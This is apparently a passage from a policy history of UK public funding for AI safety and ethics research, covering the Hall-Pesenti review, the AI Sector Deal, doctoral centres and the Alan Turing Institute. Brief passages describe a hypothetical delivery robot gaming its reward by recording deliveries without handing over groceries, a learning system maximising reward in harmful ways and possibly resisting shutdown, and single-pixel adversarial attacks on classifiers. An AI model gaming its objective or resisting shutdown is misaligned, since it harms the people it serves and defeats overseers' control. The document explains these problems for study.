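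The peers made 74 recommendations, on subjects including access to data, bias, jobs, schools, the NHS and autonomous weapons. None concerned general AI, alignment or systems more capable than people. The closest was that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, should check whether existing law on liability was adequate. The peers could foresee an AI system making harmful errors, particularly when an algorithm "learns and evolves of its own accord".

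Several other recommendations would have affected research on AI risk or its control. The government answered them in June 2018 in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*.

| What the peers wanted | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| An immediate funding competition for tools that test training data for bias | It would work with the Alan Turing Institute on bias; it did not mention a competition |
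| No public grants for AI research unless applicants explain how others might misuse it and how they will prevent that | UKRI agreed, and said that its existing ethics checks would take such concerns into account |
| Powers for regulators to insist on more transparent AI where safety is critical | Too much emphasis on transparency could deter the development of AI and deny patients good care |
| A global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical development of AI | It listed the new British bodies for AI and did not commit itself to a summit |

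In its answer on misuse, UKRI promised little beyond peer review and the responsible innovation framework, which EPSRC had rarely used in judging proposals. The Lords' proposed rule would have made researchers think about harm from their own projects, but it would not have funded anyone to study the dangers of AI as a subject.

The government's reply on bias suggests that seeming remote was not the only reason long-term risk missed out. Bias was already hurting people, and a committee of peers had asked for a dedicated competition, but the government still did not promise one. It did put £9 million into a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. That was about 1 per cent of the value of the AI industry package that followed the 2017 Hall-Pesenti review, which was worth up to £950 million from government, industry and universities.

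### Who paid for research on long-term risk

FHI began in 2005 in an Oxford school endowed by James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, was one of its three founders and also gave it money.

The largest British award came from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research in all subjects. In 2015 it gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. That is £1 million a year, slightly more than UKRI later paid for a single node of the TAS programme. The centre spent some of the money on the nearer effects of AI.

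American donors were important too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ran a grant competition funded mostly by Musk and awarded $1.5 million to a joint Oxford-Cambridge project. The applicants' proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, was for a centre that would work out policies for governments and companies to adopt as AI came to exceed human abilities in most areas. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, agreed to give FHI up to £13.4 million over three years, more than the Leverhulme Trust had promised Cambridge over ten years.

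Some public money reached the field through the European Union. The European Research Council awarded about €2 million to a project led by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, on how to make decisions under uncertainty about catastrophic threats, including threats other than AI. UK research councils do not seem to have made any comparable grant for long-term AI risk in these years. Academics with suitable posts at Oxford and Cambridge could have applied for one in responsive mode, but it is unclear whether any did.

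## The 2017 Hall-Pesenti review and the programmes that followed

In March 2017, two months after the government replied to the MPs' report on robotics and AI, ministers announced a review of how Britain could expand its AI industry. Much of the new public money for AI over the next few years followed from it, including a programme to train about 1,000 doctoral students at 16 centres. Two of the centres had safety or responsibility in their names. The review had not called for research on those subjects, and the idea of studying them seems to have come mainly from the universities that bid for the money.

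### How to grow an industry

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, led the review with Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech, the technology division of an AI company. They consulted more than 100 experts and published their report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, in October 2017, seven months after the review was announced. Ministers had asked them how AI could "best thrive and grow in the UK", according to the UK government's press release *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), which put the possible gain to the economy at £630 billion.

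Hall and Pesenti left out ethical and social questions, as well as the robotics industry, which had its own strategy. They wrote that the ethical and social questions were beyond the scope and expertise of a review about industry, and that they could not have settled them in the time anyway. But they thought the AI industry could not grow without public trust, so they urged companies and experts to earn it and to show that they treated people fairly. EPSRC had reasoned similarly about responsible innovation after the dispute over GM crops.

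The review's 18 recommendations fell into four groups. The table gives examples from each, with the results ministers later reported in the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) and elsewhere.

| Group | Examples of recommendations | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data trusts, which let organisations share data on agreed terms | Three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich |
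| Skills | Masters courses paid for by industry, 200 more PhD places, Turing fellowships | Company-funded Masters places, 16 doctoral centres, £46 million for fellowships |
| Research | Making the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI | The Institute added AI to its remit |
| Uptake | An AI Council, and guidance on explaining decisions made with AI | Ministers formed the Council, and the Institute and the data protection regulator published the guidance |

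None of the 18 recommendations was for research on AI safety or long-term risk. The guidance on explaining decisions came closest to AI ethics, and Hall and Pesenti placed it among the measures to get more organisations using AI. Pesenti said in the press release that the proposals came down to "three fundamentals": access to data, the supply of skills and the uptake of AI. Safety came up in the same release as a benefit of AI, since driverless cars would make the roads safer, and in the need for people to be confident that data was used safely.

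An agenda of this kind favours some research on AI risk over the rest. A company that wants to sell a delivery robot needs customers and regulators to believe that it is safe and fair, so work on assurance or ethics can count as help for industry. Alignment research on systems that nobody can yet build is much harder to justify in those terms. But Hall and Pesenti named no theme for safety research of any sort, and nothing in their report favoured verifying robots over aligning more capable systems.

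### The AI Sector Deal

The government responded in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, one of several agreements between ministers and particular industries. Hall and Pesenti signed its foreword along with two ministers. Pesenti was by then vice president of AI at Facebook.

The package was worth about £950 million. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* divides this into up to £603 million of newly allocated money and up to £342 million from existing budgets:

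£603 million + £342 million = £945 million.

A further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles came on top of that total.

The £342 million, the largest item for university research in the Deal, was probably money that EPSRC already planned to spend. The government listed £300 million that EPSRC had allocated to data science and AI research and £42 million of EPSRC money for the Alan Turing Institute, and the two add up to exactly £342 million.

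Nor was all of the £945 million public money, since the total included contributions from companies and universities. These were the main items that bore on research:

| Purpose | Public money | Industry pledge |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC research on data science and AI | £300m | |
| AI doctoral centres | £100m | about £60m |
| Robotics and AI for extreme environments | £93m | £69m |
| The Alan Turing Institute | £42m | |
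| AI in services such as law and insurance | up to £20m | up to £12m |
| New technology for public services | £20m | |

The £93 million for extreme environments paid for robots to work in places such as nuclear plants, offshore installations, deep mines and space, partly to support "safer working practices for people". A robot that inspects a store of nuclear waste, for example, spares a worker from radiation. Because this is a safety benefit of using AI, a search for spending on "safety" could easily miscount the programme as funding for research into the dangers of AI. Some of the engineers probably had to study those dangers as well, but the money was not for that purpose.

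The Deal did not discuss general AI, alignment or catastrophic risk. It cited two DeepMind programs as evidence of the strength of British AI: AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, and its successor, which had taught itself to beat AlphaGo.

None of the Deal's new money was for alignment, but researchers could still propose alignment projects in responsive mode. The Deal listed 159 current EPSRC grants in AI technologies worth £83 million, an average of about £0.52 million.

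### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Ministers dealt with ethics through a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a budget of £9 million. It was the nearest thing Britain got to the standing commission on AI that MPs had asked for in 2016. The MPs had wanted the commission based at the Alan Turing Institute, but ministers put the Centre inside government.

In the Sector Deal, the UK government gave the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the task of ensuring "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" in AI. According to the government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), a progress report, the Centre's first two large reviews were to cover the use of data to shape what people see online and the potential for bias when algorithms make decisions. The Centre chose these more immediate subjects, although the wording of its brief did not rule out studying the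 risks of much more capable systems.

Both were current problems, and the peers who reported in 2018 had also worried about bias. The Centre's purpose was to advise ministers on such problems, and it did not give grants for university research. Its £9 million was about what UKRI later spent on three nodes of the TAS programme. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

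### A thousand doctoral students

The Deal contributed most to safety research through doctoral training. UK research councils fund many PhD students through centres for doctoral training, which admit a group of students each year, teach them together and then supervise their separate projects. Each centre has a theme, and universities compete to host one.

In February 2019 UKRI announced 16 such centres in AI at 14 universities. It put in £100 million, and by the account in UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, partners such as companies and the NHS added £78 million and the universities £23 million. For about 1,000 students, that comes to

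£201 million ÷ 1,000 ≈ £201,000 each,

of which UKRI paid about £100,000. Ministers spoke of 1,000 PhDs over five years and UKRI of training about 1,000 students over eight. Both fit a plan for five yearly intakes of 200, starting in 2019, with each student taking about four years. The last intake would then finish in 2027.

The themes followed the Deal's interest in applications. Four of the centres were about health or medicine, two about the environment, two about speech and language, and one about music. The University of Cambridge's centre in "AI for the Study of Environmental Risks" used AI to study hazards in the natural world. Only the centres at King's College London (Safe and Trusted AI) and the University of Bath (Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI) had titles that referred to possible harm from AI.

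King's planned for about 65 students and Bath for at least 60, together roughly one in eight of the programme's 1,000. At the programme's average of £100,000 a student, UKRI's share would be about £6.5 million for King's and £6 million for Bath, though the actual grants may have differed. Even so, the two centres must have cost the public far less than the £93 million for robots in extreme environments.

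### Safe and Trusted AI at King's and Imperial

King's College London ran its centre with Imperial College London. In *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (King's College London, 2019), the two universities called an AI system safe if people had some grounds for expecting it to behave correctly, and trusted if ordinary users could rely on it and its decisions.

By this definition, safety depends on the evidence people have about a system and on someone having said what correct behaviour is, so the definition belongs mostly to assurance. A robot that had never hurt anyone would not count as safe if nobody could give grounds for expecting it to keep behaving correctly.

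The centre's students were to pursue safety through symbolic or model-based AI, in which engineers write down what a system knows and wants in a language that people and proof tools can read. Its research areas included verification and testing, logic, and automated planning, in which a program works out a series of actions that will reach a goal. A planner for the grocery robot might have three actions to choose from:

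| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the customer | The pavement is clear | The robot is at the door |
| Hand over the bag | The robot is at the door | The customer has the bag |
| Scan the door code | The robot is at the door | The system records a delivery |

Suppose the engineers give the planner the goal of a recorded delivery and have it find the shortest plan. The plan will have two steps, driving to the customer and scanning the code, and the customer will get no groceries. The learned robot that dropped the bag in the hedge had the same fault, but here an engineer can see it before the robot leaves the shop, because the goal and the plan are both written down. If the engineer adds a second goal, that the customer has the bag, the shortest plan has three steps and includes handing over the bag.

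The planner adds a step only if the conditions in the middle column hold, so every plan it returns will reach the goal if the table is accurate. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) calls such solutions "correct by construction". Explicit models also make decisions easier to explain. If the robot stops halfway down the street, it can report that driving requires a clear pavement and that the pavement is blocked.

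A neural network that has learned to deliver groceries from examples has a very large number of numerical weights instead of such a table. Researchers can test how the network behaves and try to prove limited things about it, but in 2019 they could not get the kind of guarantee that a planner provides with almost no extra work. This was a good reason to choose explicit models if students were expected to produce proofs within four years.

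The universities also had a more practical reason. *PhD programme*, the STAI CDT's account of its training, describes King's and Imperial as renowned for symbolic AI and lists logic, verification, planning and computational argumentation among the fields in which they had leading researchers. A university bidding for a doctoral centre needs supervisors, and few professors will change fields for a bid. British computer science departments had been strong in logic and verification for decades, and the Verifiable Autonomy project at Liverpool had drawn on the same tradition. Britain's early public funding for AI safety went to proofs about explicit models partly because the researchers who could win it already knew how to write such proofs.

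Like an assurance case, the approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because nobody knows how to list the actions and conditions for answering any question a person might type. On 14 February 2019, a week before UKRI announced the centres, the American company OpenAI presented GPT-2, a neural network that wrote passable English prose and had 1.5 billion weights in its full version. Later systems of that type were a large part of the reason ministers decided in 2023 that AI safety needed its own institute. Methods for explicit models could help with such a system in limited ways, for example by checking each action it proposes against a written rule, but they could not show which actions the network would propose.

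Some students nevertheless worked on questions close to alignment. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* lists a 2020 paper by Jazon Szabo on why values and norms matter for safe AI, and one by Nandi Schoots on the safety of inductive logic programming, in which a program learns from examples, as a neural network does, but produces rules that people can read. STAI CDT reported that Szabo contributed a paper on value alignment to another conference in 2022. The label "safe and trusted" was broad enough to cover fairness as well, and the centre's news that year included a paper by another student, Mackenzie Jorgensen, on the effects of supposedly fair classification systems.

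The centre took its first students in September 2019. They would have finished a four-year course around the time the government founded the AI Safety Institute.

### Accountability at Bath, and a later centre at York

According to the University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable responsible and transparent AI* (2019), its centre would recruit engineers, social scientists and people with a policy background as well as AI specialists, so that decisions on "how and when to use it or not" would be informed and ethical. Students took a four-year course that combined a research Masters degree with a PhD. The university called the people it hoped to produce "specialists with perspectives", a phrase it still uses in *Shaping the future of AI*.

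Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at Bath who had helped write the principles of robotics in 2010, took part in launching the centre. ART-AI's *Dr Joanna Bryson talks about the work of the new Centre* describes its aim as producing graduates who know how AI can be "ethically, safely and effectively deployed". The centre treated safety as one of several considerations in deploying a system and did not tie it to any one technical method. ART-AI's *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI* lists subjects ranging from robot safety and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to public policy and emotion in people's dealings with machines.

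For the grocery robot, a student at King's might prove that every plan ends with the bag in the customer's hands. A student at Bath might ask whether the town should allow the robot on its pavements. Questions like the Bath student's do not need a formal model and apply equally to a neural network. They could also extend to whether anyone should build a system more capable than people, though that question is not prominent in the Bath centre's published themes. *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI)*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of British research centres, lists the themes as transparency, policy making, engineering applications, and "risk, safety and trust".

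Such words had become common in bids by 2023, when UKRI held a second competition for AI doctoral centres, with £117 million. The average grant was nearly £10 million, against just over £6 million in the first round. The shortlist in UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023) included at least four bids with titles about safe, dependable or trustworthy AI. One was a new bid from King's. Another, from Ibrahim Habli at the University of York, proposed a centre in the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems, and was one of the 12 that UKRI funded. The University of York (2023) announced the award on 31 October, two days before the government launched the AI Safety Institute. The centre's theme came directly from York's older work on safety cases, so its main subject was still autonomous systems, even though UKRI chose it in the year of ChatGPT's greatest publicity.

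### The Turing AI Fellowships

Hall and Pesenti had also recommended fellowships to attract leading AI researchers to Britain and keep them there. The government initially planned ten and later put £46 million into the scheme. A fellowship pays for a researcher's time and usually for a small team over several years. Because the scheme was designed to recruit and keep talented people, the subject of the research depended largely on what each fellow wanted to study.

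A few fellows chose to work on safety or robustness. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford held a fellowship on safe and robust AI, and Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge held one on trustworthy machine learning. Both studied systems that learn from data, so their work was closer to the fastest-advancing technology than that of most supervisors at King's.

Gal's field, Bayesian deep learning, develops ways to measure the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. An ordinary network may give a confident answer about an image unlike anything in its training data. In 2016 Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, then both at Cambridge, published a way to detect this that takes little computation. The researcher runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. If the network has learned to recognise what is in the image, the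 answers should agree.

Suppose the grocery robot sees a person in an ordinary coat, and three runs put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96. These results are close together, so the robot can act on them. For someone in a carrot costume, the runs give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.6, which an ordinary network might have reported without a warning, but the wide spread shows that the estimate is unreliable. The engineers can program the robot to slow down or call a human operator whenever the spread is large.

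"Safe" in this work means that a system detects when it can't handle a situation reliably and responds cautiously. This is useful for a robot, a medical scanner or a chatbot, and it doesn't require anyone to specify a model of the world first. However, it doesn't prove that the system is safe, and a network can be consistently wrong, in which case its runs agree and the robot keeps driving. It also doesn't address a system that understands its situation well but pursues the wrong goal.

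## The Alan Turing Institute's work on safety and ethics

The Turing AI fellows mostly worked at universities, but their scheme was named after the Alan Turing Institute in London. The Institute had been the national institute for AI since 2017, so it was the obvious place for publicly funded research on the dangers of AI. Its researchers studied some of these dangers, writing guides on the ethical use of AI in public services and looking for ways to prove that small changes in a neural network's inputs would not change its answers. But ministers had founded the Institute to study data, and it had limited control over what its academics worked on.

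### An institute for data science

Big data was on David Willetts's 2013 list of eight technologies, along with robotics. In the 2014 Budget the Chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for an institute to study it. The money came through EPSRC, which held a competition for university partners. More than 20 universities applied, and Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick won. The Institute opened in 2015 with its headquarters in the British Library. Each of the five universities contributed £5 million, so for its first five years it could count on

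£42 million + 5 × £5 million = £67 million,

or about £13.4 million a year.

The most detailed account of how this worked is *How not to build an AI Institute*, a hostile essay by Alex Chalmers, reposted by Muffett (2025). Chalmers, who writes about technology policy, interviewed current and former insiders. Academics who joined the Institute kept their university jobs and often came in for no more than a couple of days a week. One former employee described them as "a set of sole traders". The universities also expected to get their contributions back as grants. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million, while the universities that had joined later paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

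An institute built like this will mostly collect research its members are already doing. Few British academics worked on alignment in 2017, and several of those who did were in groups such as FHI that relied on private donors. The Institute was therefore unlikely to take up the subject unless its leaders or EPSRC sought it out.

In a February 2016 report on big data, the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a council on data ethics. In response, the Institute set up a Data Ethics Group under Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. The Institute added AI to its remit the following year, as Hall and Pesenti had recommended.

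In December 2018 UKRI announced £48 million for two research programmes at the Institute from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which later also paid for the TAS programme. The first programme, with £38.8 million, would apply data science and AI to four areas of science, industry and government. The second, with £9.2 million, would use the same methods to study how the industrial revolution affected people's lives, in partnership with the British Library. The University of Southampton's *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research* (2018) mentions neither safety nor ethics. Nevertheless, the first programme helped to pay for the Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible and ethical data science.

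The Institute grouped much of its research on the dangers of AI under the heading "safe and ethical AI", which covered fairness, transparency, privacy and robustness. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge researcher who also held a Turing AI Fellowship, led this work. David Leslie led the ethics research in a separate public policy programme.

The Institute does not seem to have published the cost of either, and its main funder, EPSRC, would have struggled to calculate it. By 2023 EPSRC was giving the Institute £15 million a year in core funding, which paid for rent, management and part of some research programmes. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), written by an expert panel, reported that it was difficult to tell from the Institute's documents how it had used this money.

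### Guides for public servants

In June 2019 the Institute published Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, a guide for people who design or deploy AI systems for public services. The government based its official guidance on it. Leslie began with the harms such systems can cause, including discrimination, invasion of privacy, unreliable results, and decisions that nobody can explain or challenge. He then set out what a project team should do about them, from its first planning meeting until the system is in use.

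Suppose a council runs grocery robots for residents who struggle to get to the shops, and uses a model to decide who gets the service. Under Leslie's guide, the team would first ask whether the service is a good idea and who might be worse off because of it. It would then check whether its data leaves anyone out, such as people who have never asked the council for help, and whether the model uses a detail like postcode that can stand in for race. The team would also have to define a fair outcome, because definitions can conflict, and keep records so that a named person could answer for each decision. Before the launch it would train the staff, who might otherwise follow the model blindly or ignore it.

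In the guide, "safety" mostly meant accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, but one short passage came close to discussing alignment. Leslie warned that a system that learns from rewards might maximise its reward in a way that harms people and that its designers never anticipated. He recommended extensive simulation, monitoring in use, efforts to make the system easier to interpret, and a built-in way for people to override it or shut it down.

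British public servants therefore had official-looking advice on a central problem of alignment four years before the government founded the AI Safety Institute. Leslie presented the problem as something for project teams to watch for and did not call for a research programme on it. His remedies depend on people noticing when the system misbehaves and on the system not resisting when they try to stop it. It is reasonable to assume this of a council's robot, but not of the systems Cotton-Barratt was worried about in 2016.

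The Institute wrote its other main guide, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Data protection law gives people rights when a computer makes an important decision about them, and organisations wanted to know what they had to explain. The two bodies first put several hypothetical cases to citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester. In medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, the jurors cared more about accuracy than explanation. They put more weight on explanations when a system sifted job applications or made recommendations about offenders.

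The guidance describes six kinds of explanation. Suppose the council's model gives each applicant a score of

2a − b + 0.5,

where *a* measures how hard she finds it to shop and *b* how far she lives from the robots' depot. The model says yes to anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.4 gets 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the council turns her down. It could then give her these explanations:

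| Kind of explanation | What the council would tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | She lives too far away for her level of need; at that distance, *a* would have to be above 0.45 |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the model, and whom to ask for a review by a person |
| Data | Which facts about her the model used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | How the council checked that the model does not discriminate |
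| Safety and performance | How often the model is right, and how the council tested it |
| Impact | How the council considered the effects on people it refuses |

The rationale for a decision is easier to give when the whole model fits on one line than when the model is a neural network with millions of weights. The guidance advised organisations to prefer a simpler model where it would do the job, and otherwise to use additional tools to approximate the reasons for the network's output.

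In the essay that Muffett reposted, Chalmers complained that much of the Institute's ethics work restated familiar problems, such as the risks of facial recognition in policing, and offered few technical solutions. He preferred the work of the Vector Institute in Toronto, which had released an open tool that finds and corrects bias in training data. The Turing Institute had also built a bias classifier, for the consultancy Accenture, but it was closed. EPSRC's panel was more generous and called the Institute's guidance for policy makers "a significant achievement".

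Leslie's guide organised what researchers already knew, so it added little to the science of making AI safe. But a council officer in 2019 needed such a summary and had few other places to find one.

### Proofs about neural networks

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change a neural network's answer. Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford computer scientist who worked with the Institute and had spent much of her career on model checking, set out to prove when this could not happen. In 2018 she and two colleagues showed that changing a single pixel could make a network trained on traffic lights classify a red light as green. A car relying on that network could run the light even if its decision-making program had been proved to stop whenever the network classified the light as red.

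To prove robustness, a researcher chooses an input, notes the system's answer, and sets a limit on how far the input may shift. She then tries to show that no shift within the limit changes the answer. If she succeeds, the answer is certified for that input and limit.

The council's classifier shows how this works. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 has a score of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so she gets the service. Suppose the assessor's measurements could each be wrong by up to 0.1. A lower *a* and a higher *b* both reduce the score, so in the worst case it is

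2 × 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.2.

This is still above zero, and the answer is certified. If the measurements could be wrong by 0.6, the worst case would be

2 × 0.4 − 1.6 + 0.5 = −0.3,

and the council could not be sure that she qualifies. An error of a given size in both measurements takes off at most three times that size, so the certificate holds for any error below 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5.

Nobody can find a neural network's worst case this way. Each of the network's many units adds up its inputs and passes on the result only if it is positive, so brightening one pixel may raise the final score along one path and lower it along another. There are also too many possible images to try them all.

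In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Kwiatkowska, Xiaowei Huang and two colleagues reduced the search for images that fool a neural network to a finite one. They replaced the continuous region around an image with a set of separate points and worked through the network layer by layer, under conditions that let the checked points represent the rest of the region. The search would find any image in the region that fooled the network, provided it differed from the original only by the kinds of change they had chosen.

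A simple version of the argument, which Kwiatkowska's group also used in later work, needs a limit on how fast the score can change. With errors of up to 0.1, *a* and *b* both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the researcher tests only the four combinations of 0.95 and 1.05. Every point in the region is within 0.05 of one of these on both measures, and over that distance the score can change by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The lowest of the four scores is 1.35, so no score in the region can be below

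1.35 − 0.15 = 1.2,

which agrees with the direct calculation.

The number of tests quickly becomes unmanageable. Two inputs need four tests, but twenty need about a million, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Researchers could restrict the search to certain changes, such as scratches or different lighting, or settle for an approximate answer.

Another method, which groups in several countries developed, is to work out the highest and lowest value that each unit could produce and carry these limits forward to the final score. It is much quicker but can be too pessimistic. Imagine two units that receive the same input, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and pass it on unchanged. The network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1, so its score is always exactly 0.1 and its answer is always yes. A checker that treats the units separately allows the first to be 0.9 while the second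 is 1.1, and gets

0.9 − 1.1 + 0.1 = −0.1.

A proof can fail even when the network's answer never changes, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Much of the research in this field went into finding tighter limits that computers could still calculate in a reasonable time.

In 2022 Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied the same mathematics to AI ethics, using it to certify that a network treats similar people similarly. For the council's model, two applicants whose measurements differ by no more than 0.1 can never have scores more than 0.3 apart. The proof doesn't show whether 0.1 is the right test of similarity, which is for the council to decide.

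It is hard to say how much credit the Institute should get for this research. EPSRC's grant for mobile robotics at Oxford, one of those Greg Clark listed in 2015, supported the 2017 paper, and the European Research Council later funded Kwiatkowska's work as well. Robustness proofs, too, came largely from public funding for robotics.

A certificate covers one input, and it does not show that the certified answer is correct. If the council trained its model on past decisions that were unfair to people in tower blocks, the model's decisions could be certified as stable and still be unfair to them. A certificate also does not show that a system has the right aims. The robot that learned to scan the door code and abandon the groceries could be proven to make the same choice despite any small change in the camera image, such as from drizzle or a scratched lens, but that choice would still be wrong.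 To prove anything about the robot's aims, a researcher would need to write down what its designers intended as a condition on the network's outputs, and the designers had already got that wrong when they chose the reward.

### The 2023 strategy and EPSRC's review

In March 2023 the Institute published a new strategy, *Turing 2.0*. It organised research around three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. None of them was AI safety. The chair, Douglas Gurr, listed the "first-of-its-kind guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector" first among the Institute's achievements. Its director, Adrian Smith, named bias, lack of transparency, misuse and misleading claims among the risks of AI and wanted them solved before the technology was released. These were mostly risks of systems already in use. The strategy treated safety and ethics as a standard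 for all the research rather than as a separate challenge, so they had no obvious claim on the budget.

EPSRC's panel, chaired by the computer scientist Nick Jennings, reviewed the Institute between May and December 2023. Jennings had told MPs in 2016 that nobody in the room would be troubled by AI out of control in their lifetime. The panel praised the research and supported the three challenges. It raised concerns about governance, the strategy's implementation, relations with other organisations, financial management and operational effectiveness, but not about the absence of a programme on AI safety.

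Governance was the worst problem. The founding universities no longer provided core funding, but each board member could still veto decisions, which slowed change and made other universities feel that the Institute was not for them. Some academics saw the Institute as a competitor for grants. Officials from some departments told the panel that the Institute could not always respond as quickly as they needed. A former government insider told Chalmers about waiting 18 months for a Covid analysis that they thought a competent team could have done in one month.

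The panel also thought EPSRC was partly to blame. In the previous couple of years, EPSRC had given the Institute its core funding one year at a time, so the Institute could not start longer programmes without serious risk. UKRI's grant record *The Alan Turing Institute 21/22* describes one of these short commitments as a bridge to a larger role in a possible national AI programme. The yearly funding may have discouraged new research of any kind, including on safety.

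The panel wanted the Institute to do more on ethics. It called the Institute's ethics work integral but relatively new, and could not see how it would fit into the three challenges. It recommended that ethical insights routinely feed into the research programmes. It also noted a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. The AI Safety Institute was only a few weeks old when the panel finished, and the panel listed it among several bodies whose relationship with the Turing had yet to be agreed.

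The panel made further core funding conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It also said the core grant should be at least £15 million a year. In the March 2024 Budget, the government promised £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year.

### Whether it missed large language models

While the panel was at work, critics accused the Institute of overlooking the most important development in its field, large language models. These are neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a new national laboratory to take over from the Turing, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023). Blair's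 institute complained that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of such models or of general AI. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

Chalmers collected the evidence for this view in the essay that Muffett reposted. He noted that *Turing 2.0* mentioned large language models once in 66 pages. At the Institute's annual conference in 2023, the only talk on generative AI came from Gary Marcus, an American sceptic. Chalmers thought that senior British academics were strong in symbolic AI and probabilistic modelling and had seen neural networks as a revival of 1980s ideas. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who directed the Institute's research on the foundations of AI from 2022 to 2024, had dismissed language models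 as "prompt completion".

According to Chalmers, the Institute's senior researchers replied that they did not deserve special blame and that nobody else had seen these models coming either. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," Wooldridge said. Smith pointed to the briefings, training and roundtables that his staff had provided for officials. In September 2023, the Institute also gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models, drawing on its own researchers who studied them (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

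Chalmers overstated part of his case when he wrote that the Institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023. Researchers on its industrial revolution programme had published several such models in 2021, trained on about five billion words from books printed between 1760 and 1900. One used the same basic design as the models behind today's chatbots, though it was far smaller. Chalmers also had to add a correction because he had held a January 2025 remark by Wooldridge against the Institute, which Wooldridge had left the previous summer.

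Even so, the argument that criticism of the institute relies on hindsight is weak by 2022. It is reasonable for early 2019, when OpenAI presented GPT-2 and few people expected what followed, although national newspapers did cover it. But OpenAI described the much more capable GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years before it released ChatGPT. The institute had time in between to study how such systems might go wrong, and it employed people who knew how to train a language model, but nobody there had both the authority and the wish to make this a priority.

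The Institute's guides and proofs suited systems that sort things into categories, such as the council's model or a camera that reads traffic lights. A chatbot that can write code or give advice on chemistry raises different questions for research on AI risk, including what it can do. In 2023 ministers wanted people who could answer those questions quickly, but the Institute had not prepared to answer them.

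### The turn to defence

The Institute's troubles continued despite the £100 million. In October 2024 it opened a consultation on redundancies that affected about 140 of its 440 staff, and 93 employees wrote to the board in December to say they had no confidence in the leadership. By the following spring the chief executive, Jean Innes, was planning to close or hand over almost a quarter of the Institute's 101 projects, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. She argued that the Institute, which was founded for data science, had to modernise because AI had advanced so far.

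Ministers wanted a much larger change. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, wrote to the board proposing that the Institute shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Lord Vallance, a science minister, later told Parliament that the recent reforms were progress but the Institute still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

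The Institute's defence work had impressed even its critics. Its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which brings researchers together with policy makers, won praise from EPSRC's panel for its evidence and from Chalmers for engaging with the latest AI research. The government had also made the Institute a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in November 2024 to study threats to national security from attacks on AI systems and from their misuse. A turn to defence therefore left room for work on the dangers of AI, but it favoured dangers from hostile states and criminals over those from the systems themselves.

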